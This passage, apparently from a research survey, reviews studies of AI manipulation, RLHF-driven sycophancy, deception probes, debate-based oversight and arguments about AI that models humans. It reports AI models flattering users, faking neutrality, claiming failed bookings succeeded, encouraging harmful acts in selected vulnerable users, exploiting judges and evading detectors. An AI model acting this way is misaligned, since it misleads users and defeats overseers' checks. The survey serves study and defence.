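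Six of the strategies distort information: fabrication, faked authority, doubling down on an error, denying facts, obfuscation, and blaming an outside problem on the user's attitude. Five target the user's feelings: agreeing with a known mistake, flattery or excessive empathy, false urgency, encouraging dependence, and emotional blackmail. The other four are bluffing, conceding a small point as bait, pretending to share the user's goals, and feigning neutrality.

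The private reasoning matters most for strategies that leave no trace in the reply. Suppose an assistant tells a shopper that two phones have their merits. The reply is honest if the assistant reasoned that it couldn't tell which would suit her, but it counts as feigned neutrality if the assistant reasoned that it should look neutral while steering her to the more expensive phone.

Flattery, pretending to share the user's goals and feigning neutrality were the most common strategies, each averaging more than 3 points. Doubling down and denying facts never appeared in 13,000 conversations. The models therefore mostly avoided the crudest tactics even when they had a hidden goal to pursue, but someone reading only their replies could easily miss the feigned neutrality and the pretence of shared goals.

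The scores should be interpreted cautiously. The assistants were told to pursue a hidden goal and plan how to reach it, so the test measures obedience at least as much as any inclination to manipulate. The judge was told to count even one extra empathetic sentence if the assistant had planned it, and not to give zeros lightly. The four worst models averaged just over 30 points out of 150, or about 2 per strategy, which counts as slight or marginal in the scoring guide.

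Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation scores and the simulated users' resistance. But the same judge scored both. The users were also instructed to waver 30–60% of the time when the assistant touched on a weakness, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

In a further experiment, Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for encouraging dependence and emotional blackmail each fell by more than a point, but its scores for obfuscation and feigned neutrality rose. They think the increases may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. If so, the judge penalised the model for hedging, which honest advisers also do when they are unsure.

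### Detector scores and real changes of belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) compared such labels with real people's beliefs. In the study, 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In each conversation, the AI had a harmful hidden incentive (such as promoting risky investments), a hidden incentive meant to benefit the user, or no hidden incentive. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting shifts in either direction.

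The researchers then applied existing detection methods to the conversations. One used instructions from MentalManip, a collection of film dialogue that people had labelled for manipulation. Only one of nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved. That correlation was 0.137, which explains about 2% of the variation. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04.

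This agrees with the DeepMind finding that manipulative cues do not reliably predict persuasive success, but the test was harsh because it measured only the size of the change, not its direction. A user who rejected the AI's advice counted the same as one who accepted it, so a detector could be good at spotting harmful steering and still fail the test.

Asking language models to predict each person's final rating worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Even so, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 points for simply assuming that nobody would change their mind.

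### Showing people the tactics

Labels might still be useful if people can see them during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. After its third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag on each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could open the reply to see the relevant phrase, the tactic's name, its possible effect on them and the hidden incentive it served.

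People who saw the labels moved 3.3 points towards the AI's objective, compared with 15.3 for people who did not. They also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 out of 7) and trusted the AI's intentions less. However, they rarely confronted the AI. They did not resist at all in 40.5% of their messages, and they disputed the content of its advice about six times as often as its motives.

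A 78% reduction is large, but the labels displayed the tactic and incentive that the AI had chosen before each reply, which ordinary users cannot see. Everyone in the experiment also talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the labels help people tell bad advice from good. A general warning that made users distrust everything the AI wrote might have worked just as well, but it would have done harm if the AI had been honest.

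### How far raters agree

Before building the labelling interface, the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone. They gave up because two of them, reading the same 100 replies, often disagreed, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. Other studies have had similar trouble. In the table, alpha and kappa measure agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no more than chance would produce.

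| Study | Who rated | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Experts and laypeople | Whether a difficult reply contained a cue | alpha −0.05 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Experts and the AI judge | The same | alpha 0.15 |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Two researchers | Labels for 100 replies | kappa 0.35 to 0.49 |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | An AI classifier and the researchers | The same | kappa 0.01 to 0.11 |
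| Shen and colleagues | Two trained raters | Which tactic a reply used | alpha 0.47 |
| Shen and colleagues | Two trained raters | How manipulative a conversation was | alpha 0.61 |
| Shen and colleagues | Two trained raters | How far the AI pursued its hidden incentive | alpha 0.80 |
| Yue and colleagues | The AI judge and human raters | Total manipulation score | correlation 0.46 |

Akbulut and colleagues are somewhat reassured that experts agreed more with the AI judge than with laypeople. But an agreement of 0.15 is still very low, and it comes from a small number of deliberately difficult replies.

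The correlation of 0.46 reported by Yue and colleagues also somewhat overstates how closely the judge and the human raters agreed. Most of the judge's totals fell between 20 and 40, while some people's ranged from 0 to 120, so the researchers had to put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them. After that adjustment, the judge's scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the human scores.

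Careful raters could disagree about the same reply. In the invented example "Most people in your position wait too long, and some of them regret it," one rater might see social pressure, another an appeal to fear, and a third a useful fact. All three could change their minds if they learned how many people wait and what happens to them.

The raters in Shen and colleagues' study agreed most about whether the AI was pursuing its incentive. This suggests that people may find it easier to recognise where a conversation is heading than to name the tactic in a particular sentence. However, the raters assessed only 17 conversations in this way, and checking for an assigned incentive is presumably easier than discovering an unknown one.

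### What a list of cues can catch

Cue counts are useful for finding blatant manipulation. The DeepMind judge was accurate on clear cases and easily distinguished an AI told to manipulate from one that was not, so an observer can recognise some crude tactics fairly reliably. A developer could run the same count on each new version of a model and investigate if the rate jumped from 2% to 10%.

Selective truth mostly lies outside that region. The message that steers the appendicitis patient towards surgery contains no threat, promise, deadline or reproach, so it would probably score zero on all eight cues. The goal-only AI had a covert goal throughout, so everything it said was manipulative by Susser and colleagues' definition. Yet the judge found no cue in 91% of its policy replies, and it persuaded people about as well as the AI told to use cues.

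A cue list can also flag justified warnings. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates a danger, so the judge must know how dangerous the thing really is. The definition of false urgency doesn't require the deadline to be fake, and the definition of guilt doesn't require the person to have done no harm. The list of 17 tactics that Shen and colleagues use includes citing experts and describing a choice in terms of gains or losses. A doctor who reports what leading researchers have found about a drug could be citing experts as a tactic, or just giving her evidence.

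Better definitions and access to the facts would remove some false alarms. They would help less with omissions, because the judge would need to know what else the AI could have told this particular person and why it didn't. Yue and colleagues try to find out why by comparing private reasoning with replies in their benchmark. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the reply, and Shkolnikov's experiments showed that a model's account of its own choices can be made up.

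A model may also recognise that the benchmark is a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. A secret target, a list of the user's weaknesses and a space for plotting all suggest that the user isn't real, and the assistant might even manipulate because the scenario seems to call for it. When Yue and colleagues put extra pressure on GPT-5.4 to steer users, the model's effect on their resistance hardly changed. Good training could explain that result, but so could the model recognising the test's purpose. Studying real conversations avoids this problem, but the auditor usually has no record of the AI's goal and no measure of what the user believed beforehand.

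## What training for human approval does to explanations

In most of those benchmarks, researchers gave the AI a hidden goal. An AI might also learn to mislead people without anyone intending it, because its training rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. This is the most concrete version of the claim that a small change in the training signal would turn an honest explainer into a manipulator.

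### From ratings to behaviour

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. The next stage is preference training, often by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices by scoring answers, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. An answer's truth matters at this stage only as far as the raters notice it and care about it.

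Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this can magnify a modest bias in the raters. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. Suppose a patient wrongly says that antibiotics will cure his cold, and the model can either agree with him or correct him. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in a share *p* of comparisons, then in the idealised version of this training

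new odds of agreeing = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵝ

where β measures how hard the developer optimises for reward. Say the model agrees 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement 60% of the time. At β = 1 it agrees 27% of the time, at β = 5 it agrees 65% of the time, and at β = 10 it agrees 94% of the time. If raters prefer the correction 60% of the time instead, agreement falls to 3% at β = 5.

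The direction of the change depends on which side of 50% the raters fall, so a tiny change in the raters can reverse it. But moving the raters from 49% to 51% at β = 5 only raises the model's rate of agreement from 17% to 23%, because a small bias needs a lot of optimisation to make a large difference.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake than to replies that correct it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies of each kind per question, and scored them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Training on approval therefore makes replies more honest in many cases but less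 honest in a large minority.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, ratings from the users themselves should produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent people.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Raters also approve of wrong answers because they lack the time or knowledge to check them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with two small models. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In a programming task, computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their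 own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on ratings of arguments about this kind of question. They had too few ratings of programs to train one for programming. Students in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests for each problem.

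Training barely improved correctness, but people approved of the answers more often. The last two columns of the table cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
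| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading model learned to cherry-pick passages, invent more believable evidence and stick to one line of argument. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't being lazy.

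No person rated programs during training, so the programming model couldn't learn what fools people by trying it on them. Training removed the mistakes that simple tests catch, and people also tended to miss the ones that remained. This could happen without any aim to deceive. Klenk's idea of indifference fits better, because training kept whatever worked, whether or not it helped evaluators see if the answer was right.

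When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model got better at the task and its wrong answers misled people far less often. For programming, they defined correctness as passing all the tests, so the good reward and the bad one differ only in how many tests a program has to pass. This change is small, but the resulting models may still differ a great deal because training applies it over and over.

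### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, for thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, it played a therapist to users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it learned to encourage them.

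The researchers then had only 2% of the therapist's users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them and gave nearly everyone else proper advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the behaviour, as the model scored about the same as it had before training.

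Williams and colleagues also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A friend who had seen the forecast could fairly ask the same question, but here it served to keep the user from finding out about the booking error. The filter did not remove it.

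The users were other language models, some of which had instructions that made them reward bad advice. The researchers admit that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiments show what training does if such users exist, but they don't measure how many real users are like this.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

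In a trial before the launch, users liked the new version, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' judgment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* helps explain why such trials can mislead.

In experiments reported in 2025, people rated a sycophantic AI's advice about personal conflicts more highly, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again, but the advice left them less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

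### Saying more than the model believes

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how training for user satisfaction affects misleading claims. An assistant in a simulated shop knew some of each product's features, while the shopper could see only the price. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the feature the shopper wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
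|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common. The assistant's information therefore supported 73% of its positive claims before training (87.5 out of 120.2) and only 39% afterwards.

Liang and colleagues found that the model's claims had drifted away from its beliefs, so it had not simply become confused. They estimated those beliefs from the probabilities the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. Their index of the drift rose by 0.285, on a scale where 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly or reverse them perfectly (as a consistent liar's would) and 1 means that the two are unrelated.

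True but misleading statements also became more common, and their estimated harm to shoppers' choices nearly doubled, exceeding that of unsupported claims after training. These findings depend on an AI judge's labels, and people who did the same labelling hardly agreed (alpha between 0.03 and 0.18), so the figures for false claims about features are more reliable. If the findings hold, rewarding satisfaction pushes models towards misleading people in ways that a fact-checker is least likely to catch.

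### Sycophancy that was already there

Preference training may be less to blame for sycophancy than people often assume. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, or flattered users who asked for personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

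On personal advice, the average score was 47% after pretraining, 78% after supervised fine-tuning and 79% after preference training. Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate example answers. Training for human approval may still have contributed indirectly, since developers take some of these examples from existing models, which may have learned from human ratings to flatter people.

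Two of the three models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, had a further stage of training that rewarded answers a computer could verify. Between preference training and the final version, OLMo 3's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%, while Tülu 3's rose only slightly from 92%. Rewarding verifiably correct answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will answer independently of users' opinions when its answers can't be checked.

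*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from. A model changes its answer only if a suggestion outweighs its initial preference for that answer. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore be hard to influence, or it may just have been very sure to begin with. To account for this, Yao, Parihar and colleagues compared questions on which the models had been about equally sure, across 13 versions of small open models.

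The study found two habits of deference with different origins. Models fresh from pretraining already deferred to claims included in a question, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to those of someone described as unreliable. But they largely kept their answers when a user only objected afterwards. Every model with later training gave way to such objections more often. If the user named another answer, most of them abandoned answers they had been sure of nearly as readily as ones they had doubted.

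Deferring to a professor can be sensible, because professors are often right. Dropping a firm answer because someone is unhappy with it looks much more like seeking approval, and this is the habit that appears after pretraining. Training at that stage includes imitation as well as ratings, so the finding is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results.

A weaker form of the small-change claim is true. Wen and colleagues and Liang and colleagues found that changing the reward can make a model considerably more misleading. But a model trained without any human ratings would still be sycophantic.

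### Adding an opponent

Rewarding persuasion does not always lead to manipulation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that whether more persuasive AI systems leave people further from the truth depends on whether the persuader has an opponent.

The judges answered questions about stories they could not read. In *consultancy*, one AI that had read the story argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In *debate*, two AIs that had read it argued for opposite answers. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

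The researchers then used the same method to make both the consultants and the debaters more persuasive: they generated several versions of each argument and chose the one that seemed most likely to convince a judge. This made the AI judges less accurate with consultants but more accurate with debaters.

Having an opponent changes which arguments work best. Suppose an AI consultant has to argue for antibiotics for a man with an appendicolith, which weakens the case for them. The consultant does best to leave the appendicolith out, because the man doesn't know to ask about it. But if an opposing AI has also seen the scan, it can mention the appendicolith and point out that the consultant didn't. The omission then hurts the consultant's case more than admitting the problem would have. One debater can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to look for whatever the other is hiding.

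This works only if the opponent knows about the omitted fact and the judge can tell that it is real and matters. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers note that without verified quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was right. Consultancy is also an unflattering stand-in for an ordinary assistant, which isn't assigned the wrong answer half the time.

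Later studies trained the debaters instead of selecting arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the improvement described in its title, using the same kind of reading questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's approval as the reward. When the model worked alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

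The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved the problem but kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

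Debate has also helped people when neither side had a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology, after arranging for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone consultant made no significant difference. The improvement on a related question that had not been debated was not statistically significant.

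Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When several similar AI judges discussed a debate, lone dissenters gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. An opponent seems to help most when it has information the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when both sides had the same information.

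It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate did best for any given difference in ability, but all four methods worked less often as that difference grew.

### Looking inside the model

A patient can't see why an adviser left something out, but a developer can record what happens inside the model as it writes. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read a property such as dishonesty from this internal activity. To train one, researchers first collect examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers. They run the model on each example and record its activity at one layer as a long list of numbers, *h*. They then find weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

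score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. Finally, they test the probe on new examples.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trained its probes on pairs in which the model's answer was identical and only the user's preceding message differed, so the wording of the answer can't reveal the label. But the probe may learn to recognise the request instead of the dishonesty. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found this problem in probes trained to distinguish deceptive instructions from honest ones. Those probes could still identify which instruction the model had received when its reply contained no claim that could be a lie, and they did not consistently pick out the replies that were lies.

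Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. An earlier probe scored 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, it did little better than guessing. A model trained to sabotage code may represent what it is doing as sabotage, while a model that has drifted into making errors people miss may have no similar representation for a probe to detect.

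Newer probes do better at detecting lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested them on falsehoods that a reader could not identify from the transcript. It used questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, added a hint that made the model change its answer, and then asked whether it would have given the new answer without the hint. A reader could tell whether the reply was false only by knowing how the model usually answered. The study reports that probes can detect deception that a model never puts into words.

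*AgentDecept* (2026) used separate probes to detect falsification, concealment and equivocation by AI agents. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of runs containing falsification, but at 1% it detected only 18.9%. A detector covering all three behaviours identified 35.9% at the 2% threshold. Most of the examples were of falsification, so the results provide much less evidence about concealment. The probes measured activity in one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts written by Gemini, so they can show that the deception was recognisable from the transcript but could not have detected Gemini's internal aims.

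Many deception probes detect a narrower range of behaviour than their name suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes and found that some of the "deception" probes had in effect been trained on examples of lying. A probe for lies would probably miss a surgeon who quotes only the survival rate, because the surgeon says nothing false. A broader probe can flag honest statements. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about what the company knew of software faults. A general deception probe flagged the answer, and it also flagged harmless fiction. A probe trained on overt lies correctly did not flag the Boeing answer.

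Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in each of their three models that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model more or less sycophantic. They derived each pattern from pairs of answers that differed only in whether the model agreed with the user. An honest adviser also agrees with users who are right, so detecting agreement isn't enough to detect flattery.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) found that probes miss a model that believes its own excuses. Approval training might produce either that kind of model or one that lies. Liang and colleagues' shop assistant made claims it did not seem to believe, which a probe could detect. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice, but if it does,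 the model resembles Wei Dai's biased adviser more than a liar.

These studies mostly separate lies from truths, or deceptive instructions from honest ones. *AgentDecept* comes closest to testing misleading selection of facts, but it set its false-alarm rate on neutral turns, which a probe is less likely to flag by mistake than honest summaries that leave a lot out. A direct test would use pairs of short, true explanations with equally large omissions, one written to inform readers and the other to steer them. Researchers would have to train the model to steer using rewards instead of instructions, so that the probe could not just detect the instruction, and then try the probe on a new subject. Such a test would bear directly on alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant's prediction that a model's internals will not separate manipulation from explanation.

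## The argument for AI that does not model humans

Garrabrant's prediction is part of an argument for avoiding the problem. If nobody can tell whether an AI is explaining or manipulating, developers could try to build one that has no model of humans, or only a model too crude to use for manipulation. It would work on subjects like physics and engineering.

An early form of the idea appears in *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and a behaviourist genie may model minds only in some simple, approved way. One aim is to keep it from manipulating its programmers. Garrabrant and DeepMind's Ramana Kumar made a broader case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They worry about AI systems that learn to predict what looks good to people with limited time and information, rather than what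 those people actually want.

### Work that looks good

Suppose a city wants an advanced AI to design its transit system, but its engineers aren't sure the AI is safe. They first run it on data from invented cities, some outlandish. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers' trust in these designs should depend on whether the AI models humans.

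An AI that models only trains, roads and journeys can make a design look good mainly by making it good. If it also models what engineers approve of, it can produce a bad design that appeals to them. If such designs are easier to find than good ones, the engineers should expect to approve bad designs.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say the AI produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and the engineers like 90 of the good ones. If they also like 10% of the 900 bad designs, they approve another 90, so an approved design has a 50% chance of being good. If they like 90% of the bad designs, they approve another 810, and the chance falls to 10%. That is no better than picking a design without looking at it. In general,

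odds that an approved design is good = odds that any design is good × (share of good designs approved / share of bad designs approved)

The odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1 in the first case and 1/9 × 1 = 1/9 in the second.

A human model might also improve the designs, since the passengers are people. If it raised the share of good designs from 10% to 50%, an approved design would again be good half the time, even if the engineers liked 90% of the bad ones. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher at DeepMind, makes a similar objection. Shah agrees that less independent audits increase the risk, but thinks getting the AI's design right matters far more. That may be true, but the engineers would then depend completely on the AI being designed well. When they approve good and bad designs equally often, their inspection adds nothing, and they wouldn't find out if the AI were badly designed.

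Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence. The *mutual information* between two things is how much you learn about one by observing the other. An AI's model of humans increases the mutual information between its designs and the human judgment used to audit them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. The higher such a student scores, the less you can tell from the score how well they know the subject.

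### Who does the selecting

An AI's knowledge of what engineers like does harm only if the AI uses it to choose between designs, or if someone chooses between versions of the AI.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that an AI without a human model doesn't avoid the problem entirely. When engineers see a flaw, they reject the design, change the AI and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the engineers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this *outer-loop* optimisation. In *in-loop* optimisation, the AI itself searches for designs that people will approve. They worry much more about in-loop optimisation because it happens more often. The AI could compare a million designs in an afternoon, while engineers might reject ten versions in a year.

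*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to testing whether an AI is aligned, or does what its developers intend. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned AI, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. Developers who discard each AI that fails and try another random method until one passes will end up with an aligned AI half the time. If they instead train the AI to pass the test, and misaligned systems need only a small change to pass, the chance that the AI is aligned probably stays near 10%.

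MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence on it and offers the money to the first person round the corner who can say it in French. Anyone who sees Bob's poster can look up the answer, so his test does not select for people who speak French.

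The 50% figure holds only if each new attempt is independent of the earlier ones. Engineers usually fix the faults they notice and leave the ones they miss, which is closer to training the AI to pass. MacDermott acknowledges that developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signals of alignment, so developers can't cleanly separate the signals they train on from those they hold back. The two loops therefore differ in degree, though the difference is large.

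Selection can also produce misleading work when the reward involves no human judgment. This happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. Leaving people out of the reward is not enough to prevent misleading work if the reward misses the same errors that people miss.

### "Close in design space"

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument concerns bugs. Developers may build something slightly different from what they intended, so they want all nearby designs to be safe too. An AI with a good psychological model of people can infer which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such an AI is close "in design space" to one that uses this knowledge to manipulate people. This is a version of the small-change claim, that a small change would turn an honest explainer into a manipulator.

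They also imagine that a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the AI's objective. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy people's preferences would work to frustrate those preferences. Shah doesn't find this convincing, because it assumes that developers will insert a mathematical goal into a finished general-purpose optimiser and never be able to correct it. He does accept the concern about manipulation.

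One commenter objected that the argument from closeness proves too much. In the commenter's example, Taylor is a data scientist at a police department whose detectives waste time on cases they never solve. Taylor wants to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict which crimes are solvable. Nobody would advise Taylor to drop the project, even though by Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning this model might seem too close to one that plans the perfect crime, since both would have to predict which crimes go unsolved.

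The commenter is right about Taylor's model. It multiplies some recorded facts by weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. To make it plan crimes, someone would have to add a goal, a way of generating plans and a way of carrying them out, which is nearly all the work of building such a system. So a system isn't close to being dangerous just because it contains knowledge of a dangerous subject.

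The objection is weaker against an AI that already generates plans and picks the one with the highest score. Replacing "predicted quality" with "predicted approval" in the scoring rule would be enough to make it seek approval. Similarly, the model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to predict persuasion could not have persuaded anyone by itself, but a chatbot became more persuasive when it used the model to choose between drafts. How close modelling humans is to manipulating them therefore depends on the rest of the system, and Kumar and Garrabrant offer no way to measure it.

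### A boundary with people on the outside

In February 2021, Garrabrant gave a different reason in the comments on LessWrong's *2019 review voting results*. Garrabrant thought the 2019 essay had probably failed to convey it. Drawing a line between good and bad behaviour seems very hard where the difference is subtle, but developers don't have to draw that line. They need a boundary that excludes all the bad behaviour and includes enough good behaviour to be useful. An AI that thinks about transistors or quantum computers, and never starts thinking about humans, might stay within such a boundary.

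This rule would exclude a lot of harmless thinking, including everything a good teacher thinks about her pupils. Airport bans on large bottles of liquid have worked in a similar way. A guard who can't tell water from liquid explosive can still enforce the ban, but will confiscate a lot of water.

Eli Tyre, who later moderated a debate between Garrabrant and Shah, suggested that good strategies for dealing with people are continuous with bad ones, because good communication shades into manipulative persuasion. In a subject that doesn't involve people, an AI can succeed by mastering the subject or by tricking whoever judges its work, and these strategies are far apart. Tyre wondered whether this gap would make deception easier to notice.

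The suggestion is plausible for the work itself. An engineer can improve a transistor in many small steps, none of which resembles a lie. But an AI usually also has to report its work. It could truthfully state how fast its transistor switches at 20°C and leave out that the transistor fails at 80°C. There is the same range of selection and emphasis between this report and a complete one as in a message about appendicitis. The gap that Tyre describes is therefore much clearer in designing the transistor than in explaining the design to a manager who will not test it.

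At the end of February, Garrabrant told Shah that he had a clearer idea of which kind of closeness mattered. Garrabrant still suspected that a system that models people could easily turn into one that manipulates them, but was now mainly concerned with what an observer can see inside the system. Garrabrant thought that with 20 years of serious work, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI's superintelligent thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans, but saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that is trying to manipulate its overseer from one that is helping legitimately.

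This changes the argument from a claim about small changes to a claim about what looks alike to an observer who can see the model's internals. It also avoids the objection about Taylor, since anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression and see that it isn't planning a crime.

### Shah's replies

Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect when an AI's intended work resembles manipulation, but was much more optimistic about oversight. Shah thought oversight could include searching a model for signs of deception, training it on cases designed to make it fail, and checking what it would have done in other circumstances.

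Shah's main reply was that an AI's task mostly determines how much it models people, not who gives it feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant had treated human modelling as something developers should either do very well or not do at all, but Shah preferred to rate the amount of it on a scale from 0 to 10. An AI that designs transistors will learn mostly about transistors, even if a person checks its work. One that does sales or marketing has to learn a lot about people, however its developers train it.

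This matters for *iterated amplification*, a proposal by Paul Christiano in which an AI learns from human experts who have AI helpers. Garrabrant worried that such methods bring models of humans into every task. Shah thought developers could use the method to build an AI that was excellent at physics but knew little about people.

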